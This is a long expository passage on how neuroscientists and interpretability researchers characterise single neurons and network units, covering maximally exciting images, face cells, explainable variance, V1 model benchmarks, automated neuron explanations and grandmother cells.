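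The evolved pictures also helped predict how a cell would respond to photographs. The cell responded more strongly to photographs that a separate image-recognition network represented similarly to the evolved picture than to dissimilar ones. But the evolved picture itself excited the cell most.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, moved most of the search out of the animal. They worked on V1 in mice, in four steps:

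1. They showed each of five mice 5,000 natural images, for half a second each, and used calcium imaging to record more than 2,000 cells per mouse. They showed another 100 images ten times each to test the model.
2. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict every cell's response. It achieved 77.8% of the performance that the noise in the recordings allowed.
3. They chose 150 cells per mouse that responded reliably and that the models predicted reasonably well. For each, they started from a random image and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the predicted response fastest.
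4. Over the following days, they showed the finished images to the same cells, with brightness and contrast matched.

If *r*(*x*) is the predicted response to image *x*, each change in the third step is roughly

*x* → *x* + *η* ∇*r*(*x*)

where ∇*r* is the gradient of the predicted response and *η* sets the size of the step. The researchers also constrained the search, as people usually do, because it can otherwise produce meaningless speckle.

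Textbook accounts of V1 predict that the result should be a Gabor patch, a striped patch like the filters in the energy model. Many of the images instead had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Walker and colleagues compared them with four alternatives:

| Alternative to the synthesised image | Cells tested | Synthesised image stronger | Significantly stronger | Alternative significantly stronger |
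|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cell's best linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| The best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| The best of 5,000 natural images, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches is the most informative, because standard models of both simple and complex cells predict that no stimulus should excite a cell more than the best Gabor patch. The result may be partly specific to mice, though, since other researchers who used a similar method on macaque V1 mostly got the familiar edges and stripes.

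Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo published a similar experiment in 2019 on V4, an area between V1 and IT. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses recordings of this kind, describes the design. Three monkeys saw 640 grey pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, and the researchers modelled each recording site using the activations of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then synthesised some images to maximise a site's activity, and others to excite one site while keeping the rest quiet. The images made to maximise activity typically raised it about 40% above the site's highest response to a natural image. Those made to excite only one site were less successful.

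DiCarlo told Neuroscience News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful" (*Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*).

### What the best image leaves out

How much the best image reveals depends on the kind of cell. For a linear-nonlinear cell, the best image at a given contrast is a scaled copy of the filter *k*, because that makes the weighted sum *k* · *x* largest. This image doesn't show the shape of the curve *f*.

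An energy-model cell responds equally to its preferred stripes wherever they fall, so many images excite it equally well. A search for the most exciting image stops at the first of these it reaches, and you can't tell from that one image that the cell is complex rather than simple.

Repeating the search from different starting points can reveal other images that excite the cell. When Walker and colleagues did this, they got much the same image each time, which suggested that few other images would excite the cells they had selected. But *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) looked for varied images that would excite the same cell, also in mouse V1, and found them. For many cells, the image had to have a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field, but the texture in another part could be in various positions.

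The image that excites a cell most can be a poor description of what the cell does, even if the image is reproducible. Walker and colleagues used each cell's synthesised best image as a linear filter, predicting that the cell would respond more strongly to images that resembled it more closely. These predictions were worse than those from the ordinary linear filter, although the synthesised image excited the cell more. A cell can respond very strongly to a narrow range of images and follow a different rule for most others.

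The result also depends on which pictures the search can produce. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches side by side on each recording site in macaques. One used a generator of texture-like pictures, and the other a generator of realistic pictures of objects. At one site in IT, the first search produced a brown curved surface and the second produced a bird standing on grass. The two pictures excited the site about equally, and the curve of the bird's neck was similar to that of the brown surface.

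| Area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| IT (rear part) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

An experimenter with only the object generator might have called the IT site a bird detector. Wang and Ponce conclude that such cells respond to local patterns that different objects can share. Their measurements support this, but not strongly. They mapped which parts of each picture best accounted for the response. The two maps from one site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with almost zero for maps from different sites.

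### Cells with a least favourite image

A search for the image that excites a cell most also misses whatever makes the cell fire less. Suppression is hard to see in a cell that is almost silent, because its firing rate can't go below zero. But many cells fire noticeably even when the animal is looking at a blank grey screen, so suppression is easier to see in them.

Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied such cells in macaque V1 and V4. They fitted networks to the recordings, kept the cells whose responses the networks predicted well (only about half of those in V4), and ran 1.2 million natural images through the networks. For cells that gave graded responses to most images, they examined the images predicted to excite each cell most and least.

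A cell's worst images, the ones it responded to least, resembled one another about as much as its best images did. A V4 cell might fire most for one arrangement of contours or colours and drop below its baseline for a different, equally specific arrangement. In simulations of the classical models, by contrast, a simple cell's worst image was its best one with the stripes shifted, and a complex cell's worst images had nothing in common. The worst images for real V1 cells also differed from the best in orientation, stripe width or texture.

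The researchers then tried to predict the V4 models' responses to other images from how similar each one was to the cell's best and worst images. This explained 23% of the variation on average, compared with 4% when they used randomly chosen images instead of the best and worst. The two extremes therefore tell us something about the cell, but they leave most of its behaviour unexplained.

Most of these results come from the fitted models. Franke and colleagues did not show the synthesised worst images to the animals. They did confirm with recordings that the test images with the lowest predicted responses tended to push activity below baseline, and independently trained networks gave consistent results for the extremes.

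### What do face cells respond to?

Around 1970, Charles Gross and his colleagues were recording from a cell in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT) that did not respond to anything they showed on the screen. When one of them waved a hand in front of the screen, the cell fired vigorously. They spent hours testing paper cut-outs and found that the cell responded best to the shape of a monkey's hand. Gross's group and others later found cells that responded to faces.

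Researchers now usually look for face cells with functional MRI, which shows patches of cortex that are more active for faces than for other things. According to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, macaques have six of these face patches in each hemisphere. Electrically stimulating the patches distorts how faces look but not how other objects look. Whether a cell counts as a face cell depends on a few comparisons. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, for instance, counted a cell only if it responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruit.

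Sceptics have long objected that nobody could test a cell on every possible stimulus. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* replies that experimenters did try textures, gratings, brushes, snakes, spiders and food, and got almost no response.

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken, Prince and colleagues examined these weak responses by recording in and around face patches while monkeys viewed hundreds of objects. The cells responded to some objects more than others. From these responses alone, the researchers could predict how strongly each cell would favour faces if they described the objects using the features of a network trained to recognise objects in general, but not if they used only colour and simple shape. This suggests that a face cell responds to a broad combination of visual properties, many of which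 faces happen to have.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, asked whether the same combination also determines which faces a cell prefers. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each image by 60 numbers taken from AlexNet. They modelled a cell's response as

*r* = *c* · *f*

where *f* is the list of 60 numbers and *c* holds the cell's weight for each. If a face cell follows one general rule, then fitting *c* to faces and fitting it to objects should give similar weights. The two sets of weights were almost unrelated. Units inside AlexNet, which do follow one rule, passed the same test, so the method itself was unlikely to be the reason.

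The timing of the responses helped explain this. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two sets of weights did resemble each other. The cells then changed their tuning together, in less than 20 milliseconds. In one patch, 62% of cells clearly reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions, and weights for finer facial details emerged. Objects without faces caused no such change.

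Averaging over the whole response would hide this. If roundness adds 10 spikes per second early and subtracts 10 later, a researcher who counts all the spikes together will find that roundness has no effect.

Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a move from detecting a face to identifying it. Consistent with this, they could reconstruct a face's identity better from the later responses. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the study, says the switch could also reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. Under either interpretation, Vinken's result fits the early response better than the late one. "Face cell" fairly describes what excites the cell most, but not which properties of a face it signals, or when.

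### Artificial or natural stimuli?

Two essays in the same 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* took opposing positions on which stimuli to show a cell. *In praise of artifice*, by Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon, defended simple, artificial ones. An experimenter can change a grating's orientation without changing anything else, while in photographs many properties vary together. If a model fails to predict the response to a photograph, it is hard to tell which of its assumptions was wrong. Rust and Movshon thought natural images were better suited to testing a model than to building one.

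In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued for using natural images as stimuli because visual systems evolved and developed among natural scenes. Cells are nonlinear, so their responses to simple patterns may not predict their responses to a scene that combines those patterns. Simple stimuli also tend to test only the ideas an experimenter already has.

Later work on face cells gives some support to each side. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from these cells while monkeys viewed complex natural images. The cells responded to places where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even when something else was there. Experiments that showed faces and bodies separately, on blank backgrounds, could not have revealed this.

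Face cells respond to illusory faces, such as a pair of fried eggs that look like eyes, but researchers had to take the images apart to find out why. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* tested pieces of these pictures separately and found that most of the selectivity came from the pieces containing the "eyes", which in isolation were just parts of objects.

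Walker and colleagues fitted a model to data from natural images, then used it to generate artificial images that nobody would have thought of. This doesn't remove the problem that Rust and Movshon raised, because a network fitted to photographs can exploit properties that merely occur together in them. Testing the network's more unusual predictions on the animal is a way to find out whether it does.

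### The same methods in artificial networks

The image searches in brains grew out of feature visualisation, the technique Olah and colleagues used to generate images for their curve detectors. Feature visualisation works like the search by Walker and colleagues, but it doesn't require fitting a model first, because researchers can compute the exact gradient from the network itself.

Ponce and colleagues also ran their evolutionary search on an artificial network, without using its weights. The evolved images often activated a unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. One unit, for the label "honeycomb", responded about 1.4 times as strongly to its evolved image as to the photograph that activated it most.

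A simpler approach is to run a large collection of images or texts through the network and list those that activate a unit most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how this can mislead. They listed the sentences that most activated individual units in BERT, an early language model, separately for several collections of text. A unit's top sentences from one collection often seemed to share a clear theme, but its top sentences from another could share a different one.

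Each collection contains only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the ones that excite a unit most may share a feature that has little to do with what the unit responds to. In an image model, a unit that responded to height would look like a giraffe detector in photographs from a zoo and a tower detector in photographs from a city.

Top examples can still be useful. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two new images would activate part of a network more strongly, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 92% of the time after seeing the natural images that activated that part most and least, and 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images instead.

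Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a more serious problem with synthesised images in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They built networks in which feature visualisation produced pictures unrelated to what a unit normally did. The trick is easiest to see in a simplified form:

*a*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) *A*(*x*) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) *B*(*x*)

Here *g* is 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the noisy images that a visualisation passes through. On photographs the unit computes *A*, which might detect dogs. A search that starts from noise maximises *B* instead, which might produce a picture of anything. The search does find an image that activates the unit, but the image doesn't show that the unit detects dogs in photographs.

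A milder form of the problem occurs in networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues found that these networks process synthesised images quite differently from natural ones through most of their layers. They also proved that feature visualisation can't reliably explain a unit without strong assumptions about the network.

Later work has made the deception easier. Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that retraining a network can steer the search towards a chosen picture, with no special circuit and little loss of performance. Wang and Ponce found that even in ordinary networks, texture-like images activated units more than realistic images of objects did. This held in every layer they tested, including the final one, whose units each stand for a category of object. In the rear part of IT, by contrast, the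 two kinds of image ended up exciting neurons about equally.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat such cases as a reason to ask how much of any finding comes from the method of measurement before interpreting it. Checking that a synthesised image excites its target is a stronger test in the brain than in an artificial network. When Walker and colleagues showed a synthesised image to a mouse, the cell could have failed to respond, which would have counted against their model. A feature visualisation is guaranteed to produce a high activation when a researcher puts it back into the network that produced it, so the informative test is on ordinary inputs, including those that activate the unit only moderately or not at all. Franke and colleagues needed a fitted model to rank more than a million images for each cell, but anyone with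 the network can compute the true ranking for an artificial unit.

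## How much of the activity in V1 has been explained?

Franke and colleagues could use only about half of their V4 cells, because their networks predicted the rest too poorly. Several groups have tried to measure how much of the activity in V1 their models can predict, and their answers range from 16% to 73%. These figures are hard to compare, because the groups used different animals, pictures and models, and sometimes calculated percentages of different things.

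### Explainable variance

A cell's response varies partly because the picture changes and partly because the cell responds differently each time it is shown the same picture. A model that receives only the picture can't predict the variation between repeats, so researchers try to remove it from the model's score.

To do this, they show some of the pictures several times. The variance among responses to the same picture, averaged over all the pictures, is the noise variance, σ². Subtracting it from the total variance of the responses, Var(*r*), leaves the explainable variance, which is the part that the pictures cause. If *E* is a model's mean squared error on new pictures, its score is

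fraction of explainable variance explained = 1 − (*E* − σ²) / (Var(*r*) − σ²)

This is the formula in Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, who took it from earlier studies.

Suppose the total variance is 10, the noise variance is 6 and the model's error is 8.4. The model explains 1 − 8.4/10 = 16% of the total variance. But only 10 − 6 = 4 of the total variance is explainable. The model's error exceeds the noise variance by 8.4 − 6 = 2.4, so the model explains 1 − 2.4/4 = 40% of the explainable variance.

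Averaging the responses before the test gives another percentage. If the experimenter shows each picture 20 times and uses the mean response, the noise variance falls to 6/20 = 0.3, the total variance to 4.3 and the error to 2.7. The same model of the same cell now explains 1 − 2.7/4.3 = 37% of the variance. The 81% that a linear-nonlinear model achieved for a guinea pig's ganglion cell was also based on the average of 20 repeats.

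"Noise" covers everything that changes between presentations of the same picture, including the animal's attention and signals from other active cells. A model can score 100% without accounting for any of that. If the pictures barely affect a cell, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the score means little, so researchers often drop cells whose explainable variance is less than 15% of the total.

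### Where the 15% came from

In 2004 Olshausen and David Field estimated that about 85% of V1's function was not understood, and they published a revised version of the argument in 2005. They calculated the 15% that was understood by multiplying the share of V1 cells that experimenters had adequately sampled by the share of response variance that models could predict.

They thought experimenters had missed 5–10% of cells because their spikes were too small to detect, another 5–10% because they didn't seem to respond to anything visual, and 50–60% because they fired too rarely to be noticed. Allowing for some overlap, they estimated that experimenters had sampled about 40% of cells, a figure they considered generous.

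The figure for rarely firing cells is the largest and also the least direct. Spikes cost energy, and estimates of the brain's energy budget suggest that cells in primate cortex fire only about once a second on average. Many published studies report higher rates than that even when the animal is looking at nothing in particular. Olshausen's slides illustrate the effect with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which the share of cells that fire faster than some cutoff *θ* is

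e^(−*θ*/*m*)

where *m* is the average rate. If the average is 1 spike per second and an experimenter overlooks every cell below 0.8, only 45% of the cells remain. Those cells average 1.8 spikes per second, so the experimenter has lost more than half of the population and also formed a false idea of how active it is.

They took the share of variance explained to be 30–40%, based on models of V1 responses to natural scenes. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 12–16%. Jack Gallant, whose group did much of this modelling, writes in his part of the review by Carandini and colleagues that one model explained about 20% of the total variance and a slightly different one explained about 40% of the explainable variance. The 15% estimate therefore roughly fits the explainable variance, and using the total variance would lower it to about 8%.

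Olshausen and Field described five problems, including biased sampling and biased stimuli. Like Felsen and Dan, they objected to the heavy reliance on bars, spots and gratings as stimuli.

They also thought the theories were biased. Neuroscientists feel some pressure to present a tidy account, which encourages them to show where a theory works rather than where it fails. Olshausen also complained that theories of V1 as a set of edge detectors paid too little attention to the problems vision has to solve. By 2005, nobody in computer vision had found even the outline of an object using filters like those of simple and complex cells.

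The fourth problem was that a V1 cell's response depends on context. Layer 4 receives most of V1's input from the LGN, but less than 5% of the excitatory input to layer 4 comes from the LGN. Most of the rest comes from other cortical cells. By one estimate, the ongoing activity of the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variance in a V1 cell's response. The response also depends on what lies around the receptive field. In one experiment on 122 cells, surrounding a small bar with a texture reduced the response by 34% on average.

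Olshausen and Field called the last problem "ecological deviance" because responses to natural scenes deviate from the models' predictions. Olshausen and three colleagues fitted a simple-cell model to cells in anaesthetised cats, then showed the cats films. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was below 0.5 for most of the cells they plotted, so the model explained less than 25% of the variance in those cells' responses. Olshausen was more worried by the pattern of errors than by their average size. Models of V1 often missed a burst of firing completely or predicted one that didn't occur. In the LGN, a linear model predicted nearly every burst, and its errors were mostly in the bursts' size.

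The 15% is best read as a rough estimate of how much of V1's activity researchers had shown they could predict. It treats the cells that experimenters missed as completely unexplained. If those cells turned out to behave like the recorded ones, the standard models would already have covered more than 40% of the population. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of V1's function is understood, because someone could predict a cell's firing perfectly without knowing what the firing is for.

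### Taking the cells as they come

Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, tried to avoid the first two problems. They recorded from all the layers of V1 in anaesthetised cats, using a probe with 32 contacts, while showing films of natural scenes, and they didn't search for cells that responded to bars. But they left out cells that fired less than once a second, so their sample of 103 still lacked the quietest ones.

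Their models had to predict whether a cell would fire in each 20-millisecond window. The score was the probability that a model would rate a window with a spike above a window without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A flexible nonlinear model beat a linear one for 94 of the 103 cells, but most cells still scored close to 0.5. They counted cells as visually responsive if they scored above 0.6, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. By that measure, 62% of cells in layer 4 were responsive, 44% in layers 2 and 3, 29% in layer 5 and 8% in layer 6. They suspected that earlier experimenters had mostly recorded from the upper layers, where the standard models work better.

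Not all of this counts against the models. Some cells gave no repeatable response to the film, so no model could have predicted their activity from it. The responsiveness of the whole area also drifted over a few minutes, and about an hour separated the long film used to fit the models from the short one used to measure how predictable each cell was.

The Allen Institute for Brain Science ran a much larger survey in awake mice. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains why: much of the classic work had used stimuli adjusted by hand to suit each cell, usually in one area at a time, and theorists needed an unbiased survey to test their models against. The researchers bred mice in which only certain kinds of cell made the glowing protein used in calcium imaging, so they could choose cells by type without first checking what the cells responded to. Buice, de Vries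 and colleagues (2018), in *Revealing principles of cortical computation using the Allen Brain Observatory*, list ten such groups of excitatory cells and three of inhibitory cells.

Saskia de Vries and colleagues published the main results in 2020, from nearly 60,000 cells in six visual areas. They showed the mice a standard set of gratings, noise, photographs and film clips, and grouped the cells by which of these they responded to reliably. The largest group responded reliably to none of them, and it was larger still in areas beyond V1. Calcium imaging can miss isolated spikes, and the mice were only watching passively, so some of these cells may well have a visual role that the survey couldn't detect. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that visual cortex is a bank of edge filters.

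### The record since 2005

Gallant's figure of 40% came from films that imitated what would cross a V1 cell's receptive field as a monkey looked around a photograph. A similar model predicted only about 10% of the explainable variance in V4, although it ignored the timing of responses. Gallant's group also found that a model fitted to one kind of stimulus, such as a rapid series of gratings, predicted responses to another kind less well, because part of the fit was specific to the stimuli.

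In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) used deep networks to predict the firing of V1 cells. Two monkeys saw 1,450 photographs, along with textures synthesised from them, for 60 milliseconds each. The researchers recorded 262 cells, of which 166 passed the 15% test. They ran the same pictures through VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, and predicted each cell's firing from a weighted sum of the activations in one of its layers. The fifth of its sixteen convolutional layers worked best and explained 51.6% of the explainable variance. A smaller network trained only on the recordings explained 49.8%.

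They concluded that V1 is several nonlinear steps removed from the image and that "edge detection" doesn't adequately describe it. But their comparison suggests a more modest conclusion. A linear-nonlinear model explained 16.3%, and a bank of striped filters that included the energy model explained 45.6%. VGG-19 added another six points, so most of the improvement came from an idea published in 1985. Those six points were spread across simple and complex cells alike, which gave no clue to what the older model was missing.

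Du and colleagues then collected far more data from mice, using calcium imaging to record 29,608 V1 cells while each mouse saw more than 30,000 images. Of these cells, 14,504 passed the 15% test. Their network explained 73% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for a linear-nonlinear model. Earlier work in mice had reached 44%, and they attribute the improvement mainly to the larger number of images and to cleaner recordings.

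| Source | Cells | Stimuli | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carandini and colleagues | One guinea pig ganglion cell | Flickering noise | Linear-nonlinear | 81% of variance in the averaged response |
| Carandini and colleagues | Monkey V1 | Simulated natural viewing | Filters with squared outputs | About 40% of explainable variance |
| Carandini and colleagues | V4 | Natural images | Similar, without timing | About 10% of explainable variance |
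| Cadena and colleagues | Monkey V1 | Photographs and textures | VGG-19 | 51.6% of explainable variance |
| Du and colleagues | The same monkey cells | The same images | Two-layer network | 56% of explainable variance |
| Du and colleagues | Mouse V1 | Natural images | Four-layer network | 73% of explainable variance |

About 49% of the mouse cells and 63% of the monkey cells passed the test. Repeating Olshausen and Field's multiplication, with 73% for the mouse and 56% for the monkey, gives roughly 35% in both cases. That is more than twice the old estimate, but the two are only loosely comparable. The calculation leaves out every cell that the instruments failed to detect, and it counts a cell that does not respond to pictures as a failure, when the cell may be doing something other than vision.

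### One small network per cell

A network that predicts thousands of cells can be almost as hard to understand as the cells. Du and colleagues therefore removed pieces from theirs for as long as it kept predicting well:

1. They varied the number of convolutional layers. One layer explained 61% of the explainable variance in the mice, two explained 71%, and three or four explained 73%. They kept two.
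2. They cut the number of filters in the first layer from 192 to 16, with little loss. The second layer had to stay large, and they settled on 320 filters.
3. They suspected that the second layer was large only because different cells needed different things from it. So they gave each cell its own network, with the same 16 filters in the first layer and up to 64 in the second, and penalised the fitting procedure for using more second-layer filters than it needed.

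The resulting models, called minimodels, needed an average of 32 second-layer filters per mouse cell but only 7 per monkey cell. They still explained 71% of the explainable variance in mice and 56% in monkeys, as much as the shared two-layer network did.

The last step of a minimodel is a weighted sum:

response ≈ Σ_c *w*_c Σ_x,y *u*_x *v*_y *z*_c(*x*, *y*)

Here *z*_c(*x*, *y*) is the activation of second-layer filter *c* at position (*x*, *y*) in the image. The weights *u* and *v*, which can't be negative, pick out the part of the image that the cell covers. The weight *w*_c determines whether the filter excites or suppresses the cell, and how strongly.

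This model is simple enough to examine part by part. The 16 first-layer filters look like familiar striped patches and centre-surround fields. Du and colleagues asked how some cells come to respond to a texture in general rather than to one picture of it. They measured this property at each stage of the minimodels and found that it rose mainly at the last step, when the model combined filters over an area, whereas in standard accounts of the visual system it builds up gradually. Cells that combined inputs over a larger area had more of it. The researchers predict that the inputs to a real V1 cell will show little of this property, and suggest that new sensors that reveal many of a cell's inputs at once may allow a test.

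Even so, a minimodel is much more complicated than a description like "responds to vertical edges". The researchers also found no sign that the second-layer filters fall into a few common types, so their account of V1 is still a long list of different cells.

Du and colleagues' reanalysis of the monkey data also weakens an earlier conclusion by Cadena and colleagues, who had inferred from their best models that V1 needs at least four nonlinear steps. A network with two convolutional layers predicted the same cells slightly better, and adding two more layers didn't help. The depth of the best network available in 2019 was therefore not good evidence about the depth of the computation in the brain.

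### Is the model that predicts best the right one?

Carandini and colleagues open their review by saying that the ultimate test of our knowledge of what the visual system does is whether we can predict its response to any stimulus. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested how much such predictions reveal about a system by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose design they knew.

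They used six networks with very different designs. Each served in turn as the target, standing in for the brain, and all six served as candidate models, usually as second copies trained from a different random start. The researchers predicted the responses of the target's units from weighted sums of each candidate's activations, much as Cadena and colleagues had done with monkey cells, and checked whether the candidate with the target's design predicted them best. This was a much easier test than one in an animal, because the responses had no noise and one of the candidates always had the right design.

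The matching design scored highest for most layers, but for several layers in three of the networks, another design scored higher. Some layers of ResNet18, which passes signals only forwards, were best matched to CORnet-S, which has feedback loops. A neuroscientist who relied on this ranking would have wrongly concluded that the network standing in for the brain had feedback. A different measure, which compares how similarly two networks represent the same images, always ranked the right design first, though sometimes by a small margin.

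Different networks also score similarly when tested against real brains. Han and colleagues looked at Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys. For V2, V4 and IT, the scores of very different designs had a standard deviation of less than 0.03. Because the differences are so small, ranking first is weak evidence that a network is built like the brain.

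The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on neuroscience's turn towards prediction and machine learning's turn towards causal explanation, explains how a prediction can be accurate without identifying a cause. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. But curing a headache with Tylenol wouldn't bring the symptoms back, because the headache didn't cause the improvement. On this view, a causal explanation is a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes in the system, and finding one requires measuring and altering the system's parts.

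Some of the V1 models pass a weak version of this test. When Cadena and colleagues fitted their models to textures alone, the models predicted responses to photographs about as well as those fitted to photographs. This improves on the filters from 2004, which changed with the stimuli. But showing different pictures changes only the input, so it doesn't show whether the layers of VGG-19 correspond to anything inside the monkey.

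Predicting V1's activity also doesn't explain what the activity is for, which is the question at Marr's top level. One theory is that V1 helps decide where the eyes move next by signalling which places in a scene stand out. Even if the theory is right, a model could predict every spike in V1 without revealing this role, because it depends on what other parts of the brain do with the spikes.

Prediction is still useful because it tests a model in a way that a plausible story about a few well-chosen cells does not. A model that predicts badly is wrong or incomplete, and the explainable variance gives a sense of how much is missing.

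### Scoring an explanation in words

Interpretability researchers have applied the same test to explanations written in plain English. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4, then the company's best model, passages of text with one unit's activation on each word or piece of a word, and asked it for a short explanation. They then gave the explanation, but not the activations, to another copy of GPT-4 and had it guess the unit's activations on other passages. The score was essentially the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

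They did this for all 307,200 units they studied in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly, as did explanations written by people. An artificial unit has no noise, so all of its variance is explainable. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of that variance, so even a very good explanation of a unit is in the same range as the better models of V1 cells.

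An explanation's score depends heavily on the test passages and the measure used. Suppose a unit is active in 10 of 1,000 passages, all of which contain the phrase "not all", and the proposed explanation is "the word *all*", which fits 100 passages including those 10. If researchers test only the passages that activate the unit, the explanation looks perfect. If they count correct yes-or-no guesses over all 1,000, it gets 91%, but a claim that the unit never activates would get 99%. The correlation between predicted and actual activity over all 1,000 is only 0.30, which is a fairer score because the explanation is wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts activity.

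In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores used to judge neuron explanations by drastically changing the labels that recorded which inputs fit an explanation. Many popular scores barely moved, but correlation was among those that changed as they should.

An explanation can also score well without capturing what the unit does for the network. Jing Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL explanations in 2023 by intervening in the model, and reported that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues, reports a similar gap in newer methods. These mostly describe components found by sparse autoencoders rather than single units, so they miss whatever the autoencoders leave out. Descriptions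 based on the text that activates a component often failed to predict how the model's output changed when the researchers turned that component up. Descriptions based on the component's effect on the output predicted this better, and combining the two kinds worked best overall.

A low score is harder to interpret. The explanation may be bad, or the model that predicts activations from it may have applied it incorrectly. The unit may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case no short description would cover them all.

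## What did neuroscience make of cells that respond to many different things?

Neuroscientists had trouble labelling cells decades before anyone tried to label artificial units. Many expected each cell high in the visual system to stand for one recognisable thing, but they found a large number that responded to many different things. Some neuroscientists now think that complex behaviour depends on these cells.

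### One cell for one thing

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He argued that cells become more specific at each stage of a sensory pathway, until a small number of active cells at the top describe the whole scene. Each of these cells would represent something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and a high firing rate would mean that it was very probably present.

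Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name of a more extreme idea, the "grandmother cell", to a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the joke, a surgeon destroys all 18,000 cells that respond only to a patient's mother. The patient still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them, and the surgeon turns next to grandmother cells.

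The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed such cells in earnest in 1967. He extrapolated from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, and from patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after brain damage. A grandmother cell responds to only one grandmother, but many cells could respond to the same one, so losing a few wouldn't matter. Barlow rejected the idea because he thought a single cell couldn't represent all the aspects of what someone sees. According to Gross, face cells aren't grandmother cells either, since even the most selective ones usually respond to a variety of other faces, though more weakly.

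### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The best candidates for grandmother cells came from humans. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports on eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. Later they showed three to eight different views of whatever a neuron had responded to.

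Researchers made 993 recordings, 343 from single cells and the rest from small groups of cells whose spikes the software could not tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. One cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the 80 other pictures. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. A third recording responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient believed both were the Sydney Opera House.

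These cells were in the medial temporal lobe, not the visual cortex. The medial temporal lobe is a group of structures that includes the hippocampus, receives signals from the end of the ventral stream and is important for memory. People who lose parts of it on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures normally. We can therefore learn little from the Aniston cell about how the visual cortex recognises a face.

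Quian Quiroga and colleagues doubted that the cells they had found each responded to only one thing. Eight of the recordings showed responses to two different people or things, and half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. They also pointed out that they would have been unlikely to find an effective picture so quickly if each cell responded to only one thing. If each cell responded to just one of 20,000 things, only about one session in five, with 47 recordings and 90 pictures, would turn up a responsive cell. The actual average was about six per session. Choosing pictures that the patients knew well must have raised the odds, but probably not by that much.

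Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. If a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things a person knows, and it has responded to *r* of *S* pictures, the relative probability of each value of *a* is

*a*ʳ (1 − *a*)ˢ⁻ʳ

assuming that every value was equally likely beforehand. For a cell that responded to 1 picture in 100, the average of this distribution is 2/102, or about 2%. Two per cent of 20,000 things is 400, so the result is compatible with a cell that responds to hundreds of things.

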